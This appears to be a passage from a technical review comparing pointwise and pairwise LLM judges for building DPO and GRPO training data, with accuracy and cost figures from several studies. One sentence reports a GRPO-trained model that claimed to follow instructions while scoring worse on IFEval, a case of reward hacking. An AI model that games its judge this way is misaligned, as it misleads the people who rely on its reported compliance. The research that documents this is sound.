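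The format also affects how judges compare with classifiers. A model trained with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork classifier scored 43.0, 6.0 and 8.4 on the same measures. The model trained with the small judge scored higher on all three when the judge compared all pairs, but only on creative writing when the judge scored single responses.

### Small judges

In *To Reason or to Fabricate*, Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026) ran an experiment in which small judges seemed to need comparisons. They wanted to reward genuine reasoning over explanations that a model makes up after recalling the answer. Their pairwise judge compared each normal solution with solutions the model had written after seeing the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the reference verdicts on quality.

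In pointwise judging, Llama-3.1-8B was right 52.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 53.9%, both close to guessing, while the newer Qwen3-4B reached 78.2%. For pairwise judging, the researchers reported a different measure, the chance that a randomly chosen good solution outranks a randomly chosen bad one, which was 68.0%, 73.2% and 78.4% respectively.

The gap for the two older judges may be smaller than it looks. A judge that calls nearly every solution good has an accuracy near chance, but its scores might still put the better solutions first, and DPO needs only their order. The pairwise judge also had an unusually helpful comparison, because the solutions written with access to the answer were usually worse. On ordinary pairs from RewardBench, Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B was instead most accurate with weighted pointwise scores.

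Training results favoured comparisons only slightly. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems, rewards based mainly on correct final answers gave an average accuracy of 54.0%. Adding a pointwise judge lowered it to 52.8%, and comparing the model's solutions with each other lowered it to 53.4%. Comparing them with the solutions written after seeing the answer raised it to 55.5%, but ordinary DPO pairs don't include such a reference.

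### Which results apply to DPO

The most relevant evidence comes from *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026), which used the same kind of judge to train models with both DPO and GRPO. This pointwise judge checks responses against written criteria and can run code. With 4-billion-parameter models writing and applying the criteria, it gave better overall results under both methods than pairwise judges built on 8-billion-parameter models. Under GRPO, the most accurate pairwise judge produced a model that claimed to follow instructions but did worse on IFEval than before training. The DPO result agrees with *AIR*, but the judges also differed in their criteria, training and tools, so the pointwise format may not be the cause.

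Ties can also make pointwise judging look worse than it is. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one prompted judge with written criteria averaged 71.3% accuracy when it compared responses and 42.1% when it scored them separately. On one set of pairs, pointwise accuracy was 26.4%, far below chance, so the researchers probably counted ties as errors. Yes-or-no answers to a few criteria produce many ties. Jiang and colleagues reduce them by scoring each criterion as the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". They use the totals either as GRPO rewards or to pick the best and worst responses for a DPO pair.

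A more capable judge should also benefit DPO when the test uses fixed responses. In the pairwise experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues, the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with the stronger judge on 90.0% of fixed pairs without reasoning and 94.8% with it. If the errors were random, 100 pairs labelled by the smaller judge would be equivalent to about 64 clean pairs without reasoning and 80 with it, according to the bound by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues. But the gains from judge size may level off. In the maths experiments by Aggarwal and colleagues, the trained model averaged 38.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, 41.9% with a 32-billion one and 41.3% with gpt-oss-120b.

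The sixfold training time does not apply to DPO, because a DPO developer labels the data only once. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, which required judging at least 1.2 million responses. For DPO, comparing responses costs much more than scoring them only if the developer compares every pair. Bansal and colleagues compared every pair in both orders, which cost $600, while rating the five responses per instruction cost $150.

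The evaluation format could affect DPO results too, since any trained model needs grading. It can't easily explain *AIR*'s result, because pointwise labels gave better results both on MT-Bench, which scores answers one at a time, and on Arena-Hard, which compares them. However, Aggarwal and colleagues tested their chat models only on benchmarks that compare answers, which may have favoured the pairwise judge. Grading the same DPO models in both formats would show whether a labelling method's advantage depends on the evaluation using the same format as the labels.
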